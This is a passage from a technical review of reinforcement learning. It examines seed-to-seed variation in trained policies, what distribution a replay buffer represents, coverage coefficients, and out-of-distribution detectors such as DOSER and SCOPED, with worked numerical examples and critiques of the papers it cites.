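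The clearest difference was in SmolVLA, a pretrained model that takes camera images and a written instruction. Four models trained on 200 demonstrations with different seeds succeeded in 1, 3, 4 and 7 of 10 attempts. In the same order, the arm never started moving in 8, 7, 4 and 0 attempts, a difference that chance is unlikely to explain (p = 0.001). When the arm did move, the models succeeded in 1 of 2, 3 of 3, 4 of 6 and 7 of 10 attempts, so there was no clear difference in how well they handled the ball.

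All four models started from the same pretrained weights and used the same demonstrations. The seed changed only the order of the training samples and the random noise during training. The demonstrations began with a pause before the operator moved, and Cowling suggests that the seed mainly affected how strongly each model learned to copy that pause.

### Language models trained with reinforcement learning

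Seeds can also affect how much a language model relies on its written reasoning. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B to decide whether an assistant should speak or stay silent at a given point in a group conversation. The model writes out its reasoning before it decides.

To measure how much the decision depends on this reasoning, Mendi and Bent cut the reasoning off halfway or replaced it with neutral filler text. Cutting it off changed 27.7% of the original model's decisions, and replacing it changed 40.3%. The difference, 12.6 percentage points, is the "dependence gap". A positive gap means keeping the first half of the reasoning preserves more decisions than filler does.

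They then trained the model with two different rewards, using three seeds for each. One reward was for correct decisions only. The other added a bonus when a correct decision depended on the model completing its reasoning.

| Reward | Dependence gap, run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions only | +0.046 | −0.070 | +0.110 |
| Correct decisions plus bonus | +0.080 | +0.110 | +0.063 |

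Someone who saw only the second run in the first row and the first run in the second row would conclude that the bonus made the model rely more on its reasoning. They would conclude the opposite if they saw only the third run in each row.

Each run's gap was statistically significant, but this only shows that the gap was real for that trained model, not what the reward usually does. Testing one model on more conversations doesn't solve this, so Mendi and Bent argue that experimenters should compare rewards across several training runs. They had only three runs per reward, so their own results can't rule out a modest effect of the bonus.

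### Measuring and reducing disagreement

Hussing and colleagues treat similar behaviour across runs as a goal of training. They define the behavioural consistency of an algorithm 𝒜 as

V(𝒜) = E_{i,j} [ E_{s∼μ} [ D(π⁽ⁱ⁾(·|s), π⁽ʲ⁾(·|s)) ] ]

Here π⁽ⁱ⁾ and π⁽ʲ⁾ are policies from two independent runs, and D measures how much their action probabilities differ in state s. The distribution μ is the average of the state distributions from all possible runs of the algorithm. A lower V means more similar behaviour. An algorithm that always produces the same useless policy would have a perfect V of zero, so Hussing and colleagues combine V with a second goal, such as a high return.

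They use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence for D, which for two sets of action probabilities p and q is Σ p(a) log(p(a)/q(a)). It is zero if the probabilities are identical and has no upper limit. In their experiments they average KL(p‖q) and KL(q‖p), since the two can differ.

Their theory concerns Boltzmann policies, which choose each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/α). The temperature α controls the randomness. At a low temperature, the agent nearly always takes the action with the highest estimate, so a slight difference in the estimates can reverse its behaviour. Suppose one run values two actions at 1.0 and 0.9, and another run values them at 0.9 and 1.0:

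| Temperature | Run 1 takes the first action | Run 2 takes the first action | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | over 99.99% | under 0.01% | 10.0 |
| 0.1 | 73% | 27% | 0.46 |
| 1 | 52% | 48% | 0.005 |

Hussing and colleagues proved that the divergence stays within a chosen limit if the temperature rises with the disagreement between the two runs. For any κ > 0, let both runs use the temperature

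α(s) = max{ α_min, maxₐ |Q⁽¹⁾(s,a) − Q⁽²⁾(s,a)| / κ }

Then the KL divergence between their policies in state s is at most 2κ, because the logarithm of the ratio between the two policies' probabilities for an action is the sum of two terms, each at most κ. The first is the difference between the two Q-values divided by α, which is at most κ by the choice of α. The second comes from the sums that normalise each policy's probabilities. Every term in one sum is at most e^κ times the matching term in the other, so the logarithm of the ratio of the sums is at most κ. In the example above, the disagreement is 0.1, so κ = 1 gives a temperature of 0.1. The bound is then 2, well above the actual divergence of 0.46.

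A high temperature makes an agent choose worse actions more often. At α = 1, an agent choosing between two actions whose values differ by 0.5 would take the worse one 38% of the time. Greater randomness also makes the algorithm evaluate actions for which it has little data, and the critic's estimates for these may be badly wrong. In a small test with two reward peaks, Hussing and colleagues gave an agent data around only one of them. At a temperature of 0.1 the agent learned to act near that peak, but at 0.15 false estimates led it away from both.

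The formula also requires the Q-values from both runs, which a single run doesn't have. Their practical algorithm, Q-value Expectile Disagreement (QED), instead uses the two critics that many algorithms already train within one run. In each state, QED:

- samples eight actions from the current policy
- measures how much the two critics disagree about each action
- combines these differences into an average that gives more weight to the large ones
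- sets a higher temperature where this average is larger, within fixed limits on how high it can go

The temperature tends to be high early in training and to fall as the critics come to agree.

The 2κ guarantee doesn't cover QED, because QED uses two critics in one run as a stand-in for critics in separate runs. Across 18 tasks, early disagreement between the two critics predicted later disagreement between seeds (R² = 0.77). But both critics learn from the same data, so their disagreement can't directly reflect differences in the data that separate runs would collect. Some of the correlation could also come from scale, since tasks with larger returns could have larger disagreements of both kinds.

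### What QED changed

Hussing and colleagues tested QED on 18 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, with ten seeds per method and two million training steps per run. They added QED to soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that rewards randomness as well as return, and to MAD-SAC, a version that also trains its critics on data from a learned model of the environment.

| Result of adding QED | SAC | MAD-SAC |
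|---|---|---|
| KL divergence between seeds | About 100 times lower | About 100 times lower |
| Return lost at the lowest divergence | More than 10% | About 5% |
| Variation in return | No similar reduction | Up to 50% lower |

With a less strict setting, QED greatly reduced the divergence without reducing the return. The strictest settings brought the divergence close to 1 but caused the losses in return shown in the table. Part of that loss came from slower learning, because the agent has to keep exploring until its critics agree. Hussing and colleagues call the increase in training samples modest. A fixed high temperature also made the policies more similar, but at the lowest divergence its average return was about 7% below QED's.

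The variation in SAC's returns didn't fall, because some runs became unstable and failed to learn. More similar policies therefore don't guarantee more similar returns. On a difficult hopping task with a one-legged robot, QED improved MAD-SAC's performance, and with a strict setting all its runs reached the same return.

A hundredfold fall in KL divergence may also be less impressive than it sounds. These policies draw each action from a bell curve. If two curves have the same standard deviation and their centres are 0.1 apart, the divergence is 50 when the standard deviation is 0.01 and 0.5 when it is 0.1. Making the actions more random can therefore reduce the divergence a hundredfold without bringing the average actions any closer together.

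Hussing and colleagues therefore also ran the trained MAD-SAC policies and measured the distance between their actions at each step. QED also reduced this distance substantially, so extra randomness can't explain the whole effect. They then started three policies for a simulated running robot from the same position. With ordinary training, one began with a small hop, one walked, and one made a medium hop followed by a larger jump. With QED, all three began with a wide jump.

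Direct checks like these are necessary because a KL divergence of 1 allows a total variation distance of up to 0.71 between the policies' action probabilities. At γ = 0.99, the bound from Achiam and colleagues then does not rule out the policies visiting entirely different states. Hussing and colleagues regard a divergence of 1 as an important threshold for similar behaviour over many steps, and QED often stayed above it on tasks with many dimensions.

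Differences between runs can be useful, as they were for the robot policies in *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*. The researchers trained policies with several seeds, tested each one in simulation with noise added to its actions, and chose the one that succeeded most often. Success in this test correlated well with performance on the real robot. If every policy had learned to drop the peg and grasp it again, the researchers would have had no better one to choose.

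## What distribution does a replay buffer represent?

A replay buffer holds data from many successive policies, so a detector that uses it as its reference compares new data with a mixture of behaviours, including some that the agent stopped using long ago.

### A mixture of policies

Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, write the buffer's distribution as

μ(s,a) = Σᵢ wᵢ dᵢ(s) πᵢ(a|s)

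Here πᵢ is one of the policies that filled the buffer, dᵢ(s) is how often it visits state s, and wᵢ is its share of the data. The shares add up to 1.

Suppose a warehouse vehicle chooses one of ten aisles and then one of ten shelves, which ends the episode. An early policy that chooses at random supplied 80% of the buffer. A late policy that always goes to shelf 3 in aisle 7 supplied the other 20%. (*A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses the same proportions of random and expert data for one of its dataset types.) Each episode has two steps, so the shares are:

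| Choice | Random policy | Late policy | Buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aisle 7, from the depot | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.14 |
| Shelf 3, in aisle 7 | 0.005 | 0.5 | 0.8 × 0.005 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.104 |
| Shelf 4, in aisle 7 | 0.005 | 0 | 0.8 × 0.005 = 0.004 |

Choosing shelf 3 in aisle 7 makes up half of what the late policy does, but only about a tenth of the buffer.

According to *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (2022), a single policy could produce the same distribution as the whole mixture. This policy never existed during training, and its action probabilities in each state are an average of the two policies' probabilities, weighted by each policy's share of the visits to that state. Most visits to aisle 7 came from the late policy, so the probability of choosing shelf 3 there is 0.104/0.14 = 0.74. A simple 80/20 average would give 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.28.

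### Buffer size and sampling

Many buffers hold a fixed number of transitions and discard the oldest when full. Suppose the vehicle trained for a million steps and drove at random for the first 800,000. A buffer that holds a million transitions contains the 80/20 mixture. One that holds 400,000 contains equal amounts of data from each policy, and one that holds 200,000 contains only the late policy's data.

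A larger buffer gives the algorithm more data to reuse, but *On the Convergence of Experience Replay in Policy Optimization* (2021) shows that it also adds bias, because the data come from increasingly outdated policies. *HarnessX* (2026), a system for training language-model agents, limits the age of its data by capping the size of its buffer. If the buffer holds 1,000 trajectories and each round adds 100, the oldest come from a model at most ten rounds behind the current one.

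The training distribution also depends on how the algorithm samples the buffer. Prioritised sampling draws some transitions more often, typically those where the value estimate was furthest off. If each of the late policy's transitions were four times as likely to be drawn as each random one, the algorithm would train on a 50/50 mixture, even though the buffer is 80/20. The method in *Variance Reduction Based Experience Replay for Policy Optimization* (2026) instead selects which past policies' data to reuse, and one of its selection rules depends on the KL divergence between the current policy and the old one.

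A detector fitted to the whole buffer may have a different reference distribution from a value function trained on selected samples from it. But no sampling rule can supply a state-action pair that the buffer lacks. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) make the same point about reweighting the data in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*.

### One environment recorded in several ways

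The datasets that Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020), in *D4RL*, published for offline reinforcement learning show how much the choice of policies matters. For simulated robots such as HalfCheetah, researchers commonly use these versions:

| Dataset | Where the data come from |
|---|---|
| Random | One untrained policy with random initial weights |
| Medium | One partly trained policy |
| Medium-replay | The replay buffer from training up to the medium level |
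| Expert | One fully trained policy |
| Medium-expert | Equal amounts of medium and expert data |

For a given robot, every version has the same physics and reward function, and only the policies that collected the data differ.

The datasets still differ widely. For HalfCheetah, *Decision Transformer under Random Frame Dropping* (2023) lists average returns of 10,656 for expert, 4,770 for medium and 3,093 for medium-replay. Medium-replay has the lowest average because it includes the agent's early attempts, which also make it the most diverse.

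A dataset's name doesn't fully identify the reference distribution. Fu and colleagues list 101,000 transitions for HalfCheetah medium-replay, while *Decision Transformer under Random Frame Dropping* lists 202,000.

### How one unrecorded action spoils other estimates

In offline learning, an OOD action is one that the dataset rarely or never contains in the given state, and an OOD state is one that it rarely or never contains at all. OOD actions cause problems during training, when the algorithm estimates the value of actions missing from the dataset. OOD states mostly appear later, when the agent acts and an unfamiliar action leads to a new state.

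The trouble during training comes from the Bellman update, which many algorithms use to learn values:

Q(s,a) ← r + γ Q(s′, π(s′))

The dataset supplies s, a, r and s′, but it may not contain π(s′), the action that the policy being trained would choose next.

Suppose the dataset contains only the late policy's trips. Choosing aisle 7 gives a reward of 0, choosing shelf 3 gives 1, and γ = 0.9, so choosing aisle 7 is worth 0.9. The dataset has no trips to shelf 4, but the network estimates its value as 5. The new policy chooses shelf 4, so the update raises the value of aisle 7 to 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. If the vehicle first had to take an unrewarded step to reach the depot, the next update would raise the value of that step to 0.9 × 4.5 = 4.05. Both values would be wrong, even though the dataset covers both steps well.

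An agent that could still act would try shelf 4, receive its actual reward and correct the estimate, but an agent limited to a fixed dataset can't. Fujimoto and colleagues call this kind of error extrapolation error. The estimates can be too high or too low, but a policy that chooses the action with the highest estimate will favour actions whose estimates are too high.

They also prove that a policy can avoid this error entirely in a deterministic environment with a finite number of states, if the algorithm stores a separate value for each pair and the policy uses only recorded pairs. One record of each pair is then enough, but not if outcomes are random, because a single trip over a slippery floor can't show how often the vehicle slips.

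### Measuring how well a buffer covers a policy

The coverage coefficient, or concentrability coefficient, measures how well a dataset covers a particular policy. For a policy π, it is the largest ratio between the policy's distribution and the dataset's:

C^π = max over (s,a) of d^π(s,a)/μ(s,a)

It is 1 if the two distributions are identical and infinite if the policy visits a state-action pair that the dataset lacks. *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (2025) explains that a large value makes it hard to learn about the policy from the dataset.

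For the late policy and the 80/20 buffer, the ratios are 0.5/0.14 = 3.6 for aisle 7 and 0.5/0.104 = 4.8 for shelf 3, so the coefficient is 4.8. It could not exceed 5 because the late policy supplied a fifth of the buffer, so every pair is at least a fifth as common in the buffer as in the policy's own data.

Now suppose shelves 3 and 4 are equally good, and a run with another training seed settles on shelf 4. That choice makes up half of the new policy's data but only 0.004 of the buffer, so the coefficient is 125. The table shows how these numbers change with the size of the buffer:

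| Policy | Last 1,000,000 steps | Last 400,000 | Last 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.25 | 2 | infinite |
| Late policy (shelf 3) | 4.8 | 2.0 | 1 |
| Other seed (shelf 4) | 125 | 200 | infinite |

Whether a replay buffer is a good reference depends on the policy, and "in-distribution" is a matter of degree. Discarding old data improves the buffer's coverage of the policy currently filling it, but worsens its coverage of a policy trained from a different seed.

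The coefficient also affects how much data an algorithm needs. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* gives a sample size sufficient to learn a nearly optimal policy, and it grows in proportion to the optimal policy's coefficient. By that formula, a coefficient of 125 calls for 26 times as many samples as one of 4.8. If the coefficient is infinite, no algorithm can guarantee a better result than the behaviour policy.

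Much of the earlier theory required good coverage of every possible policy, which in the warehouse means a coefficient of 125. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) explains that competing with an optimal policy requires coverage of only the states and actions that policy visits. If going to shelf 3 is optimal, the relevant coefficient is 4.8. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) relaxes the requirement further by capping how much data is needed for the state-action pairs the optimal policy visits most often.

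The coefficient in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) can't be computed exactly from data because the optimal policy isn't known in advance, so the paper suggests approximate measures. The right measure can also depend on the learning method. For agents that learn a model of the environment, *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) defines a weaker form of coverage that averages over the models plausible given the data.

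Good coverage doesn't guarantee that an algorithm will use the data well. Half of each medium-expert dataset comes from an expert, so the expert's coefficient is at most 2. Yet when Fu and colleagues tested the algorithms of 2020, most did about as well on medium-expert as on medium, except with the Hopper robot. Later methods do much better, so the data were not the obstacle. On a scale where 100 is expert performance, the method in *Beyond Penalization* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) scores 96 on HalfCheetah medium-expert and 68 on medium.

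### Two agents learning from the same data

If the data in a buffer were in-distribution for any agent that trains on them, two agents with the same algorithm and the same buffer should do about equally well. Fujimoto and colleagues tested this in 2018 with DDPG, a standard algorithm for continuous actions, on a one-legged hopping robot. In their "concurrent" experiment, two agents with different random initial weights trained side by side for a million steps. Only one agent acted, but both learned from the buffer it filled.

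The passive agent did much worse in all five trials. Its value estimates diverged, while the active agent's stayed stable. Fujimoto and colleagues concluded that the difference between the agents' initial policies was enough to cause this. More varied data did not solve the problem. A new agent trained on a finished buffer of a million transitions, collected with five times as much random noise in the actions, still did worse than the agent that had collected them.

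Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, extended the comparison to 57 Atari games, with three seeds per game and up to 200 million steps per run. Their "tandem" agents used Double-DQN, an algorithm that learns a value for each action. Both agents received the same batches of data in the same order, but the passive agent generally failed to learn well.

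After 100 million steps, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75% of the states in the buffer, on average. Their values tended to agree for the actions that the active agent usually took, but less so for the others. The buffer contained some of those other actions because the active agent sometimes explored at random. But if an agent has ten actions and explores on 1% of steps, each action it doesn't prefer makes up only 0.1% of its choices in a state. For a policy that visits the same states equally often but always takes one of those actions, the coverage coefficient is 1,000.

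### Separating the causes

Ostrovski and colleagues considered three explanations. One was bootstrapping, the use of an agent's own value estimates as training targets, which lets errors spread as they did from shelf 4. Another was the narrow range of recorded actions. The last was the neural network's tendency to generalise wrongly to actions that it has rarely seen. They changed one part of the experiment at a time, mostly on four of the games:

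| Change | Effect on the passive agent |
|---|---|
| It learns from the active agent's value targets | It no longer overestimates values, but still fails in all but the easiest games |
| The active agent explores more | The gap between the agents shrinks |
| The game randomly repeats the previous action | No substantial effect |
| The passive agent uses a larger buffer | Its performance falls behind more slowly |
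| It trains only the last layer of its network and shares the rest | It does as well as the active agent |
| It generates 10–20% of its own data | The gap becomes much smaller |
| It generates half of its own data | The gap disappears |

Bootstrapping therefore makes the problem worse but isn't the main cause. Extra randomness helps only if it adds records of actions the agent would otherwise rarely take. Random repeats make the game less predictable without adding such records.

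In the "forked" version, both agents started from the same trained network, so different initial weights could not explain the results. The active agent stopped learning but continued to play, and the passive agent trained on the resulting data. At the start, the passive agent's policy was the same as the one generating the data. Yet the passive agent's performance soon collapsed in all but the easiest games. The same happened when it learned to predict the actual returns, without bootstrapping. Its predictions were accurate for the common recorded actions, but it overestimated the values of some rare actions and chose those.

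These results undermine the idea that data in a buffer are in-distribution for every learner trained on them. Under the definition by Sedlmeier and colleagues, both tandem agents have the same in-distribution set because they trained on the same pairs, yet the passive agent prefers actions that are rare in that set. In the forked experiment, the buffer matched the policy perfectly at first, but training then moved the policy away from it. A buffer's suitability therefore depends on how well its data cover the policy that training will produce, which nobody knows beforehand.

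The agents in these experiments had no safeguards against OOD actions. Fujimoto and colleagues also built BCQ, which chooses only among actions similar to those in the dataset. It matched or outperformed the behaviour policy in all their main tests. Passive learning can therefore work, but the algorithm has to account for what the dataset lacks.

### Are all OOD actions bad?

BCQ keeps the agent close to recorded behaviour, and other methods lower the estimated value of any action outside that behaviour. Both approaches can rule out good actions that weren't recorded. DOSER, which Wang and colleagues published in May 2026, is meant to distinguish good unrecorded actions from bad ones.

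DOSER detects out-of-distribution actions with a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from data. DOSER adds noise to an action, and the network tries to reconstruct the original from the noisy action and the current state. The score is the distance between the original and the reconstruction, which should be small for actions like those in the dataset. A second diffusion model scores states in the same way.

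An action counts as OOD if its score exceeds a chosen percentile of the scores in the dataset, so the boundary depends on how cautious the agent is meant to be as well as on the data. Wang and colleagues use the 99th percentile for 11 of their 17 datasets, which makes about 1% of the recorded actions OOD. For some narrow datasets, such as HalfCheetah medium-expert, they use the 80th percentile, which makes about a fifth of the recorded actions OOD.

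They tested the detector on 5,000 recorded state-action pairs and on copies with noise added to the actions, using the 99th percentile as the threshold:

| Size of the noise | AUROC | Altered actions detected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.964 | 58% |
| 1 | 0.998 | 97% |
| 5 | 1.000 | 100% |

The detector raised false alarms on fewer than 1% of the original actions, but it missed 42% of the actions with the least noise, despite the high AUROC. The perfect result for noise of size 5 is less informative, because actions in these robot tasks range from −1 to 1 and that much noise usually takes them outside the range.

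Wang and colleagues also compared whole HalfCheetah datasets. They treated medium as in-distribution and medium-expert as OOD, and reported clearly larger errors for medium-expert. But half of medium-expert is medium data, so even an ideal detector of single transitions could reach an AUROC of only about 0.75, as with runs A and C in the corridors.

DOSER classifies an OOD action by using a learned dynamics model to predict the next state. The action is "beneficial" if that state is in-distribution and at least as valuable as the state the best familiar action would lead to. Otherwise it is "detrimental". DOSER pushes the estimated value of detrimental actions towards the lowest possible return and gives beneficial ones a bonus. The rule compares only the next states, so it ignores differences in immediate reward.

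Across nine robot datasets, this raised the average score to 93.2, from 91.6 when every OOD action received the same penalty. The largest gain was on HalfCheetah medium-replay, from 58.8 to 63.0. Several of the other gains were small compared with the variation between the four seeds. The results support treating OOD actions differently from one another, but most of DOSER's performance doesn't depend on it.

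Wang and colleagues also tracked which actions the policy chose during training. On HalfCheetah medium and medium-replay, beneficial OOD actions far outnumbered detrimental ones. On medium-expert, the two were about equally common, and a larger share of all actions was OOD. Wang and colleagues attribute this larger share to the dataset's narrow range of behaviour, but the lower threshold for medium-expert would also increase it.

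The distinction is only as reliable as the dynamics model, which has to predict the results of actions that are rare or absent in its training data. When Wang and colleagues used a poorly trained model on HalfCheetah medium-replay, their method could perform worse than the version that penalised all OOD actions equally.

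## Can a detector tell whether the reward, the dynamics or the policy changed?

Detecting a difference between two datasets is easier than finding its cause. SCOPED, the detector by Barkley and colleagues, perfectly separated both agents trained on different rewards and agents that differed only in their training seed.

### How SCOPED scores a transition

SCOPED treats each transition as one long list of numbers, x, made up of the observation, action, next observation and reward. It compares two properties of the reference density p at x:

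- **Score:** s(x) = ∇ log p(x) is the slope of the log density. Its squared length is large where the density changes steeply.
- **Curvature:** κ(x) = −Tr(∇² log p(x)) adds up how sharply the log density bends downwards in each dimension.

The statistic is their ratio:

T(x) = ‖s(x)‖² / κ(x)

The ratio is useful because its two parts have the same average over the reference distribution. In one dimension, the second derivative of log p is

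(log p)″ = p″/p − (p′/p)²

Averaging over p means multiplying by p and integrating. The first term becomes the integral of p″, which is zero because the density flattens out at both ends. The second term becomes the average squared score, which therefore equals the average curvature. Summing over the dimensions gives the general result.

Equal averages don't guarantee that T is close to 1 at every ordinary point, but it usually is for a Gaussian with many dimensions. If the d dimensions are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1, then s(x) = −x and κ(x) = d, so T(x) = ‖x‖²/d. With 100 dimensions, T averages 1, with a standard deviation of 0.14.

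Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) acknowledge in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* that T can cluster around a different value for other distributions. SCOPED therefore learns which values are normal by placing a small bell curve on each T value from the reference data and adding the curves to get a smooth density h. The anomaly score is −log h(T(x)), which is high when T is unusually large or small.

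SCOPED gets the score from a diffusion model, since a network that can remove noise from data also estimates the slope of the log density. Computing the curvature exactly would be slow, so SCOPED estimates it using a random vector. Evaluating a transition takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

### What a single number leaves out

Suppose the reference is the 100-dimensional bell curve, and the mean of the new data has shifted by a vector of squared length 25, such as 0.5 in every dimension. The expected squared length of x rises from 100 to 125, so the expected T rises from 1 to 1.25.

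If high values of T count as suspicious, the AUROC is the probability that a random new sample has a larger squared length than a random reference sample. The difference between the two squared lengths averages 25. Its variance is 300 from the new data plus 200 from the reference data, so its standard deviation is √500, or about 22.4. If the difference is roughly normally distributed, the AUROC is Φ(25/22.4) ≈ 0.87, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

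With the density fit, low values also count as suspicious, so the detector can flag data that lie too close to the centre, but its AUROC is only about 0.79.

A detector that used the direction of the shift would do much better. Along that direction, the two means are five standard deviations apart, which gives an AUROC of 0.9998. T measures only the length of x, so it ignores direction. T can even look normal for extreme data. If x is 10 in one dimension and 0 in the other 99, T is exactly 1, although 10 is ten standard deviations from the mean.

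### Perfect results for rewards and for seeds

Barkley and colleagues tested SCOPED on buffers from trained agents in the DeepMind Control Suite. They used each buffer in turn as the reference and the other as the new data:

| Pair of buffers | What differs | AUROC in both directions |
|---|---|---|
| Reacher, easy and hard | Reward and policy | 1.000 |
| Finger-turn, easy and hard | Reward and policy | 1.000 |
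| Humanoid, stand and walk | Reward and policy | 1.000 |
| Reacher hard, seeds A and B | Policy | 1.000 |
| Finger-turn hard, seeds A and B | Policy | 1.000 |

The SCOPED paper reports perfect results on reacher and finger-turn, where the buffers were expected to overlap, and takes them as a sign that SCOPED can detect subtle differences. But each comparison between two rewards also compares two policies, and on these tasks changing the seed alone produced an AUROC of 1.000, so the change in reward may have had no effect on the score.

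An experimenter could isolate the effect of the reward by recalculating one buffer's rewards with the other task's formula and keeping its states and actions. The AUROC between the original and the recalculated buffer would then depend only on the reward.

A new seed might also be easy to detect because the humanoid policies ran without randomness. Each observation always led to the same action, so the actions in a policy's buffer don't vary independently of the observations, and T gives the most weight to directions in which the reference data vary least.

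For example, suppose an observation o follows a bell curve with variance 1, and policy A always chooses a = o, so its data form a line on a graph of a against o. The diffusion model works with slightly noisy data, so we add noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to both o and a. T then averages 1 on policy A's data. If policy A encounters observations that are 0.5 higher, the points move along the line and the average rises only to 1.001. If a new policy instead chooses a = o + 0.5 for the original observations, the points move off the line and the average rises to about 13. Here, a different action for a familiar observation affects T far more than an unfamiliar observation does.

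Recorded rewards could have a similar effect. If the reward is an exact function of the other numbers in a transition, the data also lie on a thin surface, and a new reward formula would move them off it.

### The missing control

The seed results come from only two pairs of policies, one for each task. Testing each pair in both directions doesn't add new policies. Two pairs can show that changing the seed sometimes makes a detectable difference, but not how often it does.

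Barkley and colleagues also report no AUROC for new episodes from the same policy. For the humanoid pair, they compared the buffer used to train the diffusion model with a buffer from the other task. If the model overfit its training data, even new episodes from the same policy could look unusual.

A better test would use three buffers:

1. Fit SCOPED to some of seed A's episodes.
2. Score other episodes from seed A.
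3. Score episodes from seed B and compare them with the second group.

The AUROC between the first two groups should be close to 0.5. If it isn't, the detector is responding to which episodes it trained on. The split has to be by episode, because neighbouring transitions from one episode are nearly identical, and dividing them between the groups would make the test too easy to pass.

The test would also need many seeds to show whether a change of reward makes a larger difference than a change of seed. If AUROC is 1.000 for both comparisons, it can't show which difference is larger, because it stays at 1.000 however much further apart the scores move. An experimenter would have to compare the sizes of the scores instead.

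### When a varied reference makes detection harder

SCOPED's results varied more on the D4RL buffers, which come from agents at different stages of training. On Hopper and Walker2d, two simulated walking robots, its AUROC was nearly perfect for most pairs of buffers. The buffers were harder to tell apart on Ant, a four-legged robot, especially medium from expert and medium from medium-replay.

Medium-replay, the most varied buffer, did consistently worse as a reference for the detector on Hopper and Walker2d, and helped only in some cases on Ant. Barkley and colleagues suggest that replay buffers contain noisy and inconsistent behaviour, while expert data are varied but coherent.

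Overlap between the buffers could also explain part of this, because shared transitions limit the best possible AUROC, as with runs A and C in the corridors. A low AUROC may then be the correct result, because the reference already contains much of the "new" behaviour. It is a failure only if the aim is to identify which buffer a transition came from.

Barkley and colleagues describe their reinforcement-learning tests as sanity checks and case studies, and they don't compare SCOPED with other detectors on these tasks. A simpler method might do just as well. In their 2026 follow-up, they compared a new version of SCOPED with Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a sample is from the reference mean relative to how much the reference data vary in each direction. The two performed about equally well on features from the strongest image and language models, but the follow-up didn't include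 reinforcement learning. For the 100-dimensional bell curve, T is the squared Mahalanobis distance divided by 100.

SCOPED's results therefore show that it is sensitive to differences between agents, but its score doesn't identify their cause. Finding the cause requires comparing parts of the data separately.

### Splitting a difference into four parts

The factorisation by Wibowo and colleagues provides a way to do this. If the agent observes the full state, the probability of a recorded transition is

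p(s,a,s′,r) = d(s) π(a|s) P(s′|s,a) R(r|s,a,s′)

where d(s) is the share of time that the agent spends in state s. The KL divergence between new and old data is the average, over the new data, of log(p_new/p_old). The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the divergence splits into four terms:

KL(p_new‖p_old) = KL(d_new‖d_old) + E[KL(π_new‖π_old)] + E[KL(P_new‖P_old)] + E[KL(R_new‖R_old)]

Each E is an average over the situations in the new data. No term can be negative, so a change in one part can't cancel a change in another.

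A noisier version of the two corridors shows how this works. The agent chooses Up 90% of the time and Down otherwise. The floor sends it to the wrong corridor 10% of the time, and each corridor gives a reward of 1 in 90% of visits and 0 in the rest. Now consider four changes:

- **New seed:** the agent chooses Down 90% of the time.
- **New reward, frozen policy:** the upper corridor gives its reward in only 50% of visits.
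- **New physics, frozen policy:** the floor sends the agent to the wrong corridor 20% of the time.
- **New reward, retrained policy:** the upper corridor gives its reward in 50% of visits, and the agent learns to choose Down 90% of the time.

| Change | State term | Policy term | Dynamics term | Reward term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New seed | 0.485 | 0.879 | 0 | 0 |
| New reward, frozen policy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.209 |
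| New physics, frozen policy | 0.010 | 0 | 0.022 | 0 |
| New reward, retrained policy | 0.485 | 0.879 | 0 | 0.046 |

The pattern of zeros distinguishes all four changes. The total divergence would be misleading because it is more than 40 times larger for the new seed than for the new physics, although the new seed does not affect the return.

The state term doesn't identify a cause. In the physics example, it makes up almost a third of the total even though only the floor changed.

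The reward term is smaller after retraining because the agent now mostly avoids the upper corridor. If it avoided that corridor completely, as in the original example, the term would be zero.

These zeros also depend on the records containing everything that affects the agent and its environment. Suppose a vehicle slows down when a warning light is on, but its log doesn't include the light. If the light starts coming on more often, the vehicle will drive more slowly in the same recorded state, and the policy term will be positive even though nobody changed the policy.

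### Estimating the dynamics term with two classifiers

The four terms are easy to calculate when the probabilities are known, but an operator usually has only samples. In *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning*, Eysenbach, Chaudhari and colleagues (2020) compare dynamics without learning a model of either environment, by training two classifiers to predict whether a transition came from the new data or the old. One classifier receives s, a and s′, and the other only s and a.

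Let c be a classifier's probability that the data are new. With equal amounts of old and new data, Bayes' rule gives the odds, c/(1 − c), for ideal classifiers:

- with s, a and s′: d_new(s,a) P_new(s′|s,a) / [d_old(s,a) P_old(s′|s,a)]
- with s and a: d_new(s,a) / d_old(s,a)

Dividing the first by the second cancels the effect of how often each policy visits the state-action pair and leaves P_new(s′|s,a)/P_old(s′|s,a). The dynamics term is the average of the logarithm of this ratio over the new data.

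If both classifiers give a probability of 0.9, both odds are 9 and the ratio is 1. The transition is more common in the new data only because the agent takes that action in that state more often. If the classifier without s′ gives 0.5, its odds are 1 and the ratio is 9, so this next state is nine times as likely under the new dynamics.

The same subtraction works for the policy and the reward. Comparing a classifier that receives s and a with one that receives only s isolates a change in the policy. Comparing a classifier that receives s, a, s′ and r with one that receives only s, a and s′ isolates a change in the reward.

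Eysenbach and colleagues built their method to train an agent in one environment, such as a simulator, for use in another with different dynamics, not to detect changes. They use the ratio to penalize transitions that are less likely in the target environment. When they removed the classifier that receives only s and a, the method did considerably worse, because the ratio then mixed differences in how often the agent visited each state-action pair with differences in dynamics.

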